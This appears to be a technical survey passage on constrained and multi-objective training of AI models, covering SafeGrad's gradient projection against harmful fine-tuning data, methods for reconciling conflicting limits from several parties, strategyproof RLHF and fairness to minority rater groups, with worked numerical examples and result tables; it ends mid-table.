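Some companies let customers train a model further on their own data. A small share of harmful examples in that data, whether or not the customer put them there on purpose, can undo much of the model's safety training. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, treat safety like one of GEM's remembered tasks. The company keeps a small set of trusted examples, and each step computes a gradient g_user on the customer's data and a gradient g_safe on the trusted set. If they conflict, SafeGrad projects the customer's gradient before adding the two:

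g = g_user − (g_user·g_safe / |g_safe|²) g_safe + ρ g_safe

where ρ is a fixed weight, normally 1. With g_user = (4, 0) and g_safe = (−1, 1), the update is (2, 2) + (−1, 1) = (1, 3). A small step lowers the customer's loss by 4 and the safety loss by 2 per unit of step size. The plain sum, (3, 1), would raise the safety loss by 2.

For its safety loss, SafeGrad penalises the KL divergence between the new model's outputs and the original model's on the trusted prompts, rather than training the model to repeat set refusals. This gives information about every possible next word, so each example teaches the model more. With ten examples, 4.6% of answers to harmful prompts were unsafe, against 31.5% with ordinary training on refusals.

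Yi and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using 1,000 customer examples and 100 trusted ones. They varied the share of harmful customer examples from 5% to 25%. SafeInstr mixes the trusted examples into the customer's data, and PTST adds a safety instruction only after training. The researchers used a separate safety model to judge the answers.

| Method | Unsafe answers, 5% harmful data | Unsafe answers, 25% harmful data | Average over five shares | Average task accuracy |
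|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.9% | 53.8% | 49.36% | 94.29% |
| SafeInstr | 3.1% | 37.5% | 22.84% | 94.22% |
| PTST | 3.7% | 19.7% | 11.70% | 93.39% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.02% | 93.71% |

SafeGrad's advantage grew with the share of harmful data, though it lost about half a point of accuracy. It also had the lowest rate of unsafe answers on two other tasks and with two other models. It used almost four times as much GPU memory and time as ordinary training, partly because it also has to run the original model. The trusted examples, the harmful examples and the test prompts all came from versions of one dataset, so the results provide little evidence about kinds of harm that the trusted set doesn't cover.

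It is less clear how much of the protection comes from projection. Yi and colleagues measured only a mild conflict between the two gradients, whose cosine was 0.02 with no harmful data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. Projection is equivalent to adding |cos φ| × |g_user|/|g_safe| to the weight ρ, where φ is the angle between the gradients. If the gradients were equally long and the cosine was −0.05, the weight would rise only from 1 to 1.05.

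Projection matters more when the safety gradient is short. The new model begins as a copy of the original, so the KL loss and its gradient start at zero. A plain sum of the gradients therefore offers little protection early in training. If the customer's gradient is 40 times as long as the safety gradient and the cosine between them is −0.05, projection raises the safety weight from 1 to 3 without any tuning.

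A heavier fixed weight might work nearly as well as projection. When Yi and colleagues raised ρ from 0.5 to 100, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 4.4% to as low as 3.4%, and accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.8%. At ρ = 100, projection adds little to the total weight unless the customer's gradient is vastly longer. However, all these runs used projection, as did the tests of the two safety losses, so they don't isolate its effect. The comparison with SafeInstr doesn't isolate it either, because SafeInstr's trusted examples make up only about 9% of the training data, whereas SafeGrad computes a separate gradient from such examples at every step.

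### A rate on average, or no harm at each step

The two approaches give different guarantees. With a multiplier, training aims for a stated level of harm. If 20% of a model's answers are harmful and the limit is 10%, the penalty on harmful answers rises until the rate comes down. If the rate is 6%, the model may become more harmful in exchange for more reward. The guarantee applies only to the average harm the scorer measures on the training prompts, and only once the multiplier has settled. Before then, the model can be well over its limit.

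Projection doesn't need a scorer whose average is accurate, or time for a Lagrange multiplier to adjust. A small enough projected step won't raise the safety loss on the sampled examples. But projection has no target level, so GEM's rule alone would leave a model that gives 20% harmful answers at roughly that rate. SafeGrad's added safety gradient pulls the model towards the original model's behaviour, so it can restore safety that training has damaged but can't make the model much safer than the original. Projection also can't use slack, so a customer whose task needs slightly more permissive answers can't have them, even if the model is far below any limit the company would set.

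Small errors can also add up. If the safety loss has a curvature of 50, a step of length 0.01 with no first-order effect on the loss still raises it by 0.0025, and 100 such steps raise it by 0.25. Each new projection starts from the current model and does not correct for earlier increases. Optimisers such as AdamW, which Yi and colleagues used, can also turn the projected update back towards a harmful direction. A company that relies on projection therefore still has to measure the rate of harmful answers during training and decide what rate is too high.

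## What do these methods do when different parties' limits cannot all be met?

A company's lawyers, its customers and a regulator may each set limits on the same model. Most of the guarantees for limits rely on Slater's condition, which Kim and colleagues call a common assumption in safe reinforcement learning. It requires a policy π that meets every limit with some margin c above zero to spare:

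J_i(π) ≤ d_i − c for every limit i

The margin c keeps the multipliers finite. At the optimal multiplier λ, staying c below a limit adds λc to π's reward, and the total can't exceed the reward of the best permitted policy. So λ is at most the difference between the two policies' rewards, divided by c. If the best permitted policy earns 10 and π earns 4, λ can be at most 12 with a margin of 0.5 and at most 600 with a margin of 0.01, and it has no bound when there is no margin.

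A developer who sets all the limits can adjust them until training works. When separate parties set them, each can check that its own limit is achievable and still not know whether the limits are compatible. For example, if three customers each want at least 40% of a robot's time, their requests add up to 120%. Any two of the requests can be met together, so even checking them in pairs would not reveal the conflict.

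### One dial and two caps

Suppose a hospital's chatbot has one adjustable parameter, x, which is the share of borderline medical questions it answers. Party A, the legal department, caps x at 0.3. Party B, a patients' group, caps the share of refusals, 1 − x, at 0.3, so x must be at least 0.7. For any x between 0.3 and 0.7, the amounts by which the two caps are exceeded add up to 0.4. Suppose the reward equals x and training starts at x = 0.9.

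CPO's recovery step covers only one limit, so it does not specify an update here. No step brings both costs within their limits, so CoMOGA makes no update and x stays at 0.9.

When costs are over their limits, CRPO lowers one of them at a time. If it checks A's limit first, it turns the dial down to 0.3, where B's limit is still broken. Turning the dial up a little to lower B's cost breaks A's limit again, so CRPO turns it back down, and the dial stays near 0.3. If it checks B's limit first, the dial stays near 0.7 instead. Some limit is always broken, so CRPO never takes a step to raise the reward.

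In a primal-dual method, A's multiplier changes in proportion to x − 0.3 and B's in proportion to 0.7 − x. These two quantities add up to 0.4, so the multipliers' total keeps growing. The multipliers push x in opposite directions, so only their difference affects it. Once that difference cancels the pull of the reward, x averages 0.5 and misses each party's limit by 0.2.

The even split results only from equal learning rates, so it is not necessarily fair. If A's multiplier learned three times as fast as B's, x would average 0.4. The multipliers' growth also makes training sensitive to small gradient errors. With a learning rate of 0.01, both multipliers reach about 20 after 10,000 updates, and a 5% error in one party's gradient then affects the update as much as the whole reward does.

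Developers often cap the multipliers to prevent this, and Han set the cap at 10. In the dial example, both multipliers would rise until A's reached the cap. B's multiplier would keep rising until x reached 0.7, which meets B's limit but exceeds A's by 0.4. The cap therefore favours the party whose limit pushes x in the same direction as the reward.

| Method | Where x ends up | Excess for A | Excess for B |
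|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | No defined step | – | – |
| CoMOGA | 0.9, the starting point | 0.6 | 0 |
| CRPO, checking A first | Around 0.3 | About 0 | About 0.4 |
| CRPO, checking B first | Around 0.7 | About 0.4 | About 0 |
| Multipliers | 0.5 on average | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Multipliers, A's three times as fast | 0.4 on average | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Multipliers capped at 10 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |

These outcomes follow from the starting point, the order of the checks, the learning rates and the cap, which a developer would normally set for other reasons rather than to choose an outcome.

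### Relaxing limits at a price

Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, make the compromise explicit. They let training exceed limit i by an amount uᵢ, but charge for it:

minimise loss + h(u) subject to (cost i − limit i) ≤ uᵢ for every i

The developer chooses the price function h, which rises with every uᵢ. Training relaxes a limit until a little more relaxation would cost as much as it saves. The multiplier λᵢ measures the saving, so the update is

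uᵢ ← max(0, uᵢ − η(∂h/∂uᵢ − λᵢ))

with η a small step size. If a limit is impossible to meet, its multiplier rises, which raises uᵢ until it covers the excess. The multiplier then stops growing.

With the quadratic penalty h = (β/2)(u_A² + u_B²), the dial settles at 0.5 + 1/(2β) for any β of at least 2.5. At β = 5 this is 0.6, which relaxes A's limit by 0.3 and B's by 0.1. A larger β moves the dial closer to 0.5. The penalty can also differ between parties. With β = 30 for A and 10 for B, the dial settles at 0.425, and the reason for favouring A is written down, so anyone can dispute it.

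A penalty proportional to the total relaxation would not split the relaxation between the parties in this way. The total is 0.4 at every dial setting between 0.3 and 0.7, so the penalty would be the same throughout that range and the reward would determine the setting. If the penalty per unit were above 1, the dial would end at 0.7, as it does with capped multipliers. Hounie and colleagues show that a proportional penalty on relaxation is equivalent to giving the constraints a fixed penalty weight.

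One test of the method used federated learning, where many clients, such as hospitals or phones, train a shared model without pooling their data. The limits required each client's loss to be close to the average. Some clients had many examples from the rarer classes, which made their limits hard to meet, and training relaxed those limits the most.

For the comparison with strict limits, Hounie and colleagues ranked the clients by accuracy under each method and compared clients of equal rank. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, accuracy rose at 92% of the ranks, by up to 4.8 percentage points, but fell by as much as 23.3 points at the others. On CIFAR-10, it rose at 77% of the ranks, by up to 1.5 points, and fell by as much as 10.0 at the others. These figures are for the milder of two levels of class imbalance, but the pattern was similar at the other level. Hounie and colleagues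 intend their method to sacrifice outliers for the benefit of most clients, though a party whose limit is hard to meet may reasonably object.

Relaxation works better for correcting badly set limits. In another experiment, the limits required a digit classifier to cope with rotated, shifted and resized images. On a dataset of shifted digits, accuracy was 94.6% without limits, 93.7% with strict limits and 95.2% with relaxed limits.

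In *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024) apply the same idea to policies. They assume that some policy meets the limits with room to spare after some relaxation, which is a weaker requirement than Slater's condition. Over T updates, the average shortfall in the objective (reward minus the penalty for relaxing the limits) and the average violation of the relaxed limits both shrink as 1/√T. A second algorithm makes the latest policy converge, so a developer doesn't have to pick one from the whole run. The theory covers finite problems, but not neural network policies or learning from samples.

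One of their experiments resembles the dispute over the robot's time. A robot had to spend a minimum time in each of two areas and as much time as possible in a third, but the minimums were impossible to meet. An ordinary primal-dual method produced a policy that neglected the third area. The resilient method relaxed both minimums and divided the time among all three areas. It earned more reward, as expected with looser limits. The useful finding is that training settled on a sensible policy.

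These methods also relax limits that a policy could meet, which is a serious drawback. A quadratic penalty is almost zero for a small excess. In *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026), which uses the same penalty, the relaxation equals λᵢ/β, so any limit with a positive multiplier is relaxed slightly. If party B withdrew its cap, the dial could easily meet A's, but at β = 5 it would settle at 0.5, which is 0.2 above A's cap.

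Developers can cause the same effect by accident when they stabilise a primal-dual method. A common way to do this is to add a small penalty, with weight μ, on the size of the multipliers. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves that the solution then misses each limit by μ times that limit's multiplier, as it would under a quadratic penalty with β = 1/μ.

*Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) presents an algorithm that relaxes limits only when they are incompatible. The algorithm describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. It alternates between finding good frequencies that a policy can produce and projecting onto the set of frequencies that the limits permit. If the limits are compatible, the two results converge. Otherwise, the gap between them settles at the smallest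 shift that would make the limits feasible, and if the limits are linear, the policy becomes the best one under the shifted limits. On the dial, where x is the probability of answering a question, the gap is 0.2 for each party and x settles at 0.5.

A policy with the smallest average violation can still fail to compromise between the limits in any single run. Grontas and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a grid with obstacles, under limits on collision risk and path length. When they made both limits tight, the policy chose at random between a plan that reached the destination by too risky a route and one that wandered safely without getting there.

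### Ranking the parties

A ranking avoids prices altogether. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy to do as well as possible on the most important objective, then use any remaining freedom for the next. If Π is the set of all policies and J₁ and J₂ are the expected rewards for the top two objectives, then

Π₁ = policies in Π whose J₁ is within ε₁ of the best in Π

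Π₂ = policies in Π₁ whose J₂ is within ε₂ of the best in Π₁

and so on down the list. The ε's are small tolerances. A lower objective can only choose among policies that the higher ones rate as almost equally good.

In one version of the method, training first improves J₁ and records the value it reaches. It then improves J₂ under the limit that J₁ must stay within a small tolerance of that value. A policy has already reached the value, so the limit can be met, and the tolerance provides the margin that Slater's condition requires. The developer doesn't need to know in advance how much safety is possible.

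On the dial, the result depends on the objectives being ranked. If A comes first and its objective is to answer as few questions as possible, x goes to 0, well below A's cap of 0.3. If A's objective is only to stay within its cap, every x up to 0.3 is equally good for A. Optimising B's objective then sets x to 0.3, which still violates B's limit by 0.4. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers rankings that include such thresholds.

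Skalse and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, their methods converge to a policy that respects the ranking of the objectives. The version that compares the estimated values of actions needs a tolerance smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' values, which nobody knows beforehand. With a larger tolerance τ, the loss on the top objective can be up to τ/(1 − γ), or 10 units of reward when τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

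One study compared the ranking methods with three constrained methods on tasks where safety came first and reward second. In a grid with unsafe squares, two ranking methods were about as safe as the best constrained methods and earned the most reward. A third ranking method was the safest but earned no reward.

In the most telling test, a car had to cross a busy junction. Avoiding collisions was too difficult for every method, and all of them crashed about as often as a car acting at random. The ranking methods still got better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, because training improves the second objective when it can't improve the first. But it is a poor result for a party that ranked safety first, since the car reaches its destination more often but crashes as much as before. A ranking puts the objectives in order of importance, but it doesn't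 set a level of safety below which the car should not drive.

The parties also have to accept that a tiny gain for the top-ranked party can outweigh any loss for the others. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023) gives an alternative for machines with several control features, such as a drone with one feature for landing safely and another for planning deliveries. When the features' requirements conflict, the method weakens one or both by no more than necessary, instead of switching off the lower-priority feature. This suits requirements that can be relaxed briefly, such as a delivery deadline.

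### Keeping agents out of conflicts

Some limits are usually compatible but conflict in certain situations. For example, a drone can avoid colliding with another on its left by moving right, and with one on its right by moving left, but it may be unable to avoid both. Researchers call a situation a "leaky corner" when the drone could still satisfy either limit alone but it is already too late to satisfy both.

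Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, start from a calculation for two agents. For each pair, they compute

V = the largest achievable value of (the smallest distance between the two at any future time)

If V is at least the required safety distance, the pair can still avoid each other. This calculation is practical for two agents, but the computation required grows too quickly to repeat it for every possible group.

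Their system therefore has three layers. A learned policy steers each agent towards its goal and away from regions where several limits could conflict. If other agents come close anyway, a second layer uses V to find the pair that most urgently needs correcting. The third layer, a safety filter, then changes the agent's action to protect that pair.

A policy trained with the filter fully active from the start would have little room to explore, so Choi and colleagues introduce the filter gradually. They also don't penalise safety violations directly, because such penalties tend to make agents overcautious. In tests with small drones and simulations of crowded air-taxi routes, the layers greatly reduced conflicts and added little travel time or distance.

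The guarantee covers only one pair at a time. Once a drone is in a leaky corner, the filter protects the most urgent pair and may leave another unprotected, so the system depends on the learned policy to keep such cases rare. Finding all the leaky corners without redoing the full calculation remains an open problem. This approach cannot help on the dial, because A's and B's caps conflict at every setting.

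### Reasoning about which rule should give way

*Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2026) deals with conflicts that arise after an agent has been trained. However much training it receives, an agent will face situations where no course of action satisfies every procedure, law, norm and goal. Jones and colleagues want the agent to construct several courses of action, evaluate them and justify its choice. To do this, the agent needs knowledge of the norms, of what is practical and of the particular situation, some of which may not have been in its training data.

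An agent that reasons about what each party wants can sometimes resolve a conflict where a formula would only produce a compromise. In the hospital example, the legal department may mainly worry about questions on drug doses, while the patients' group may mainly want answers about preparing for an operation. An agent that understood this could refuse most questions about doses and answer most questions about preparation. It might still exceed one of the caps, but it could give both parties most of what they wanted.

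Jones and colleagues give no update formula or convergence theorem. They use analysis and case studies to set out what such an agent needs, but they do not show that a trained agent chooses well. A plausible justification is also easier to produce than a correct decision. An agent that may set rules aside after reasoning about them gives each party less certainty than a fixed penalty or ranking, which the parties can inspect beforehand.

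Rakow et al. (2025) do more of this work at the design stage. They translate values into goals, look for goals that an agent cannot achieve together, and define the conditions under which the agent should operate. Developers can then find and explain some conflicts before the agent encounters them, but the agent still has to recognise others while running.

### Telling an impossible problem from slow learning

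All of these responses work better if the developer knows that the limits conflict, and a broken limit is not enough evidence of that. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes infeasible states from infeasible policies. A car that is too close to an obstacle to stop is in an infeasible state. If it still has room to stop but its policy brakes too late, only the policy is infeasible, and more training could fix it.

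A multiplier can also rise when its limit is achievable. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), the limit is a minimum level of success at a task. An untrained robot can't yet do the task, so the multiplier grows at first, but it should level off once the robot has learned. On the dial, the multipliers' total grows by the same amount at every update, forever, but a developer watching the first thousand updates couldn't be sure whether the limits were impossible to meet or the policy was still learning.

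The final policy can also be misleading. Suppose A's and B's caps were both 0.6 and training kept switching between x = 0 and x = 1. Every saved policy would break one cap, but using the two policies equally often would give an average of 0.5 and meet both. No mixture would meet the original caps of 0.3. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, point out that methods which adjust multipliers can't guarantee a feasible final model without choosing at random among all the models from the run. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deliberately keeps the multipliers cycling after training so that its agents, which have to attend to several areas, change policy from one run to the next.

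Grontas and colleagues use a more direct test, which flags a problem as infeasible when the policy has almost stopped changing but still breaks the limits by more than a set tolerance. They don't test whether the gap between the policy and the limits has settled at a non-zero value, because this gap can stay constant for many iterations and then start shrinking again. Their method requires a finite problem whose workings are fully known, so it can't certify that a chatbot's limits conflict.

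This suggests a test that a developer could try on a neural network. If the limits are linear and incompatible, some weighted sum of the excesses stays above zero for every policy. In the dial example, equal weights are enough, since (x − 0.3) + (0.7 − x) is always 0.4. A developer could take the weights from the ratio of the growing multipliers, drop the reward, and train a model only to reduce the weighted sum. If the sum falls to zero or below, these weights don't prove a conflict. If it stops at the same positive value in several runs with different settings, a conflict is much more likely but still not proven, because a larger network or better training might have reached a lower value.

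Once the developer is fairly sure that the limits can't all be met, the next step is to find out which ones clash. *Trustworthy and Explainable Decision-Making for Workforce allocation* (2024) describes software that does this for staff schedules. It finds a smallest set of constraints that can't all hold and shows it to the users, who choose which one to change. This repeats until a schedule is possible, which took only a few rounds in a preliminary experiment. The software can also propose a minimal set of constraints to correct all at once, and users may accept only part of the proposal.

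A scheduling program can check exactly whether a set of constraints can all be met. For a neural network, each check is a training run with an uncertain result, and finding a set of limits that conflict by dropping them one at a time takes about one run per limit. That may be practical for ten limits but not for a thousand. In the dial example, the search would return both caps. Removing either one would solve the problem, so the hospital would still have to decide whether the legal department or the patients' group should give way.

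## Do these methods treat the parties fairly, and can a party game them?

If the legal department and the patients' group know how training will settle their dispute, each has a reason to overstate its demands. The same is true of parties that supply objectives instead of limits. Each of these parties affects the next update through the gradient of its objective, and its influence depends on how the training method combines the gradients.

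### What a party gains by exaggerating

Suppose party A's gradient gA is (4, 0), party B's is (−1, 1), and B multiplies its loss by 2. B's preferences are unchanged, but its gradient is now (−2, 2). The table gives the direction of each rule's update as an angle from gA. B's gradient lies at 135 degrees, so a larger angle is better for B. The last two columns show how much B's original loss falls per unit of distance moved.

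| Rule | Angle, honest | Angle, B doubled | B's fall, honest | B's fall, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 18° | 45° | −0.63 | 0 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | 48° | 72° | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| PCGrad | 56° | 63° | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Nash-MTL | 67.5° | 67.5° | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| MGDA | 79° | 72° | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Exaggerating its loss helps B under the first three rules and has no effect under Nash-MTL. Under MGDA it turns the update away from the direction B wants, because MGDA favours short gradients. A party that understood this would scale its loss down instead. Halving the loss turns MGDA's update to 84 degrees, but it also shortens the update, so B gains only if the optimiser restores the length, as Adam largely does.

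*FedMGDA+* (Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues, 2020) applies MGDA to federated learning and scales every user's gradient to length 1, so multiplying a loss by a positive constant has no effect. With two parties, MGDA on these scaled gradients has the same direction as Nash-MTL. Adding a constant to a loss doesn't help a user either, because it leaves the gradient unchanged. Hu and colleagues point out that it would help under a method that always trains on the largest loss. It would also help under MGDA-Decoupled, which favours objectives whose loss is high relative to their gradient.

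A party can still lie about what it wants. Suppose B submits training examples that reject almost everything A asks for, so that its gradient appears to be 170 degrees from A's. Nash-MTL bisects the angle between the two gradients, so its update moves to 85 degrees from A's. Per unit of distance, B's true loss now falls by 0.91, compared with 0.54 if B had been honest, while A's falls by 0.35 instead of 1.53. Scaling the gradients doesn't prevent this, because it leaves the false direction of B's gradient unchanged.

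Parties can exaggerate their limits just as easily. On the hospital's dial, with A's cap at 0.3 and B's minimum at 0.7, the multiplier method settled at 0.5. If A claims a cap of 0.1, the method settles at 0.4, only 0.1 above A's real cap. B can respond by demanding 0.9, which moves the dial back to 0.5. Adding a quadratic penalty for relaxing the limits doesn't help, since A's false claim still moves the dial by 0.1.

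Exaggeration can also create a conflict where none existed. If A could accept up to 0.6 and B needed at least 0.5, any setting from 0.5 to 0.6 would satisfy both. But if A claimed a limit of 0.3 and B claimed to need 0.7, the developer wouldn't know that such a setting existed.

### The cost of making lies useless

A method is strategyproof if no party can do better by misreporting its preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who compare pairs of answers and want to steer the final model. They prove that one dishonest rater can almost completely ruin the result of an existing method that maximises the raters' average satisfaction. In their example, a rater who disagrees strongly with all the others pretends to care about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody, which pulls the model away from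 what the others want.

They also prove that preventing such lies can greatly reduce the raters' average satisfaction. With k raters, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, reach only 1/k of the best possible average, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof uses a classic voting result that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

CRPO behaves like the first kind of rule on the hospital's dial. If it checks A's limit first, the dial ends near 0.3 whatever B claims. B can't gain by lying and A doesn't need to, but B's wishes have no effect on the result.

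Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this result by adding an assumption and using medians. Suppose three parties want the dial at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. The average is 0.47 and the median is 0.4. If the first party claims to want 0, the average drops to 0.37, closer to the 0.3 it really wants, but the median stays at 0.4.

Their algorithm estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer and takes the median across raters for each feature. It then picks the policy that does best under a cautious estimate of satisfaction. The added assumption is that a policy can adjust each feature independently, which is doubtful for features such as length and detail.

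Under this assumption, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater. The guarantee on average satisfaction improves with more raters only if each rater also supplies many more comparisons. One of its error terms grows as k/√n, where k is the number of raters, so doubling the raters requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep that term constant.

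### A veto for every party

MGDA never raises any party's loss, provided the step is small and the gradients are exact. Hu and colleagues argue that this gives people a strong incentive to take part in federated training, since joining a round can't make the model worse for them. MGDA protects minorities in particular. If nine parties share gA and one has gB, the average gradient is (3.5, 0.1), and a step against it raises B's loss. MGDA's update is the same as it would be if only one party had each gradient.

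The veto also stops training at the first point where any further step would hurt one of the parties. In the earlier example with losses of θ² for A and 9(θ − 1)² for B, MGDA stays at its starting point of 0.2, where A's loss is 0.04 and B's is 5.76. A party that starts with an advantage therefore keeps it, even if the other would gain a lot from a small concession.

Training under such a veto still weights the parties' losses, but the starting point and the path of training determine the weights. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* proves that, for convex losses, training approaches the minimum of some fixed weighted sum of the losses if every update is a weighted average of the gradients and no step raises any loss. Stopping at θ = 0.2 is equivalent to giving A 97% of the weight. A run that started at θ = 0.9 would stay there, which is equivalent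 to giving A 50%.

More parties make a freeze more likely. Hu and colleagues write that MGDA stops making progress once there are more users than parameters, which is too strong, since a thousand users might all agree. But if ten gradients point in random directions in a model with two parameters, the chance that some step helps everyone is about 2%. A large network has far more parameters than parties, so chance conflicts should rarely block it. Two directly opposed parties still can, and a dishonest party can create such a conflict on purpose, as in the earlier attack with a reversed gradient.

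*FedMGDA+* weakens the veto in two ways. It draws a random group of users each round, so only those users are protected. It also lets the developer limit how far MGDA may move each user's weight from a preset value. A limit of 0 gives the ordinary weighted average and a limit of 1 gives full MGDA.

### Letting the others overrule one party

*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model may have to get worse on one objective for a while to reach a point that is better on all of them. Its method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), therefore gives less weight to a loss on one objective whenever the others gain.

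For each word the model writes, PLC estimates an advantage for every objective. If the word is bad for one objective and the others gain S overall, PLC multiplies the negative advantage by

2σ(−S/τ)

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss and τ is a setting. The factor is 1 when S is zero and approaches 0 as S grows. PLC then adds the advantages using the user's weights and trains with PPO.

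The factor depends only on what the others gain, not on the size of the loss. Suppose two objectives have equal weights, τ is 0.05, and a word has an advantage of +0.2 for A and −2 for B. The plain weighted sum is −0.9, so ordinary training would make the word less likely. PLC cuts B's negative term to about 4% of its size, which raises the total to +0.06 and makes the word slightly more likely. With only two objectives, the "coalition" that outweighs B is just A. B can outweigh A in the same way on other words, but neither has much protection against a large loss.

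Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to be helpful and harmless, and a separate model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rated the answers.

| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in Context | 4.41 | 8.56 | 6.49 |
| GAPO | 5.18 | 8.87 | 7.03 |
| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 7.49 |

PLC beat GAPO, an MGDA-based method, on both objectives, so in this comparison it did not improve one objective by worsening the other. Results were similar with a 1-billion-parameter model, and removing the special factor lowered the rewards.

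But the choice of τ can decide which objective benefits. When the objectives were humour and helpfulness, raising τ from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the humour score from 0.97 to 1.69 and lowered helpfulness from 1.71 to 0.83. The total changed far less than either score. A developer tuning τ for the best total could shift the balance between two parties without meaning to.

Tan and colleagues prove that PLC keeps moving at some points where the weighted gradients cancel out and ordinary training would stop. They don't prove that it moves to a better point, and gradients also cancel at good compromises. The parties in the experiments were reward models for qualities such as humour, so we can't tell from the results whether people would accept being overruled.

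### Do minority groups lose out when everyone is honest?

Standard training from human feedback fits one reward model to everybody's choices. If 80% of raters choose a cheerful answer nine times out of ten and the other 20% choose it one time in ten, cheerful answers are chosen 74% of the time overall. The reward model therefore learns to favour cheerful answers, even though the smaller group usually prefers the alternative.

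Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a model trained on a single reward must serve a distinctive group less well than the group's own model could. The shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more unusual and its share of the data shrinks. Any shared model must disappoint someone when groups want different things, so the result is more useful for identifying who is likely to lose most than as a criticism of single-reward training.

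Their alternative first sorts raters into groups. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains that rater's choices, refits the reward models, and repeats. Training then improves the answers for whichever group currently has the lowest expected reward.

The experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating raters from two groups with different preferences. The table shows how accurately a single reward model predicted each group's choices, and how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

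| Training | Accuracy, group 1 | Accuracy, group 2 | Win rate, group 1 | Win rate, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

With a 10:1 split between majority and minority, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance. MaxMin-RLHF served both groups well, but its groups were evenly split, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row. There it leads by 8 points for one group and 1.5 for the other, on only 50 test prompts.

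MaxMin-RLHF also gives raters a reason to lie, and Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that it isn't strategyproof.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, isolated the effect of averaging in a simulation of 60 raters, of whom 20 preferred short answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. A single reward model trained on their comparisons was right 56.2% of the time for the best-served group and 40.3% for the worst. When they sorted the raters by their choices and trained a separate reward model for each group, overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9% and the gap shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 points. They describe this as majority preferences dominating, but the simulated groups were the same size, so the gap must have another cause. They also did not train a language model on the reward models.

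### Adjusting the weights between groups

Training only for the worst-off group ignores everyone else. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) gives every group some weight, and gives more to groups that have been doing badly. Each group is a client in a federated system. The server sends out the model's answers, each group scores them with its own predictor, and the server combines the scores into one reward. If one group's running average score is 0.7 and another's is 0.8, the first gets 73% of the weight and the second gets 27%. When all groups score nearly the same, APPA uses a plain average.

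The tests of APPA used two collections of survey questions. One grouped respondents by country and the other by US demographic group, such as Protestants or people earning over $100,000. The model had to predict the distribution of each group's answers. On the international questions, APPA had the highest average score and the highest worst-group score with all three models tested. For Gemma-2-2B, these were 0.861 and 0.843 out of 1. Across the experiments, APPA's worst-group score was up to 28% higher than with plain averaging.

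APPA usually beat training on the lowest score, even for the worst-off group, perhaps because the other groups' scores also contain useful information. But on the US questions, Qwen3-0.6B had a higher average when trained on the lowest score (0.823 against 0.780 with APPA). When Llama-3.2-3B had to rank the answers, training on the lowest score was slightly better for the worst-off group (0.294 against 0.285) but much worse on average (0.434 against 0.499).

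The target for each group came from a model trained to predict survey answers, so errors in its predictions would count as the group's views. The server also has no access to the groups' data, which protects privacy but makes false reports hard to detect. If the group scoring 0.8 reported 0.6 instead, its weight would rise from 27% to 73%.

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-GRPO, a version of GRPO that compares each answer's reward with the past average for users with similar tastes. Suppose that average is 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model writes four answers that all score 0.5. Standard GRPO learns nothing from them because their scores are equal, but P-GRPO gives each an advantage of +2.

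Wang and colleagues argue that standard GRPO favours common preferences because it mixes users' rewards. But in their formulas, GRPO compares only answers written for the same user, which already cancels differences in average reward between users. The benefit of their method may come mainly from keeping information about how good a whole set of answers is.

In one test, Qwen3-8B had to pick the next film a user watched. The last column gives the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups.

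| Method | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
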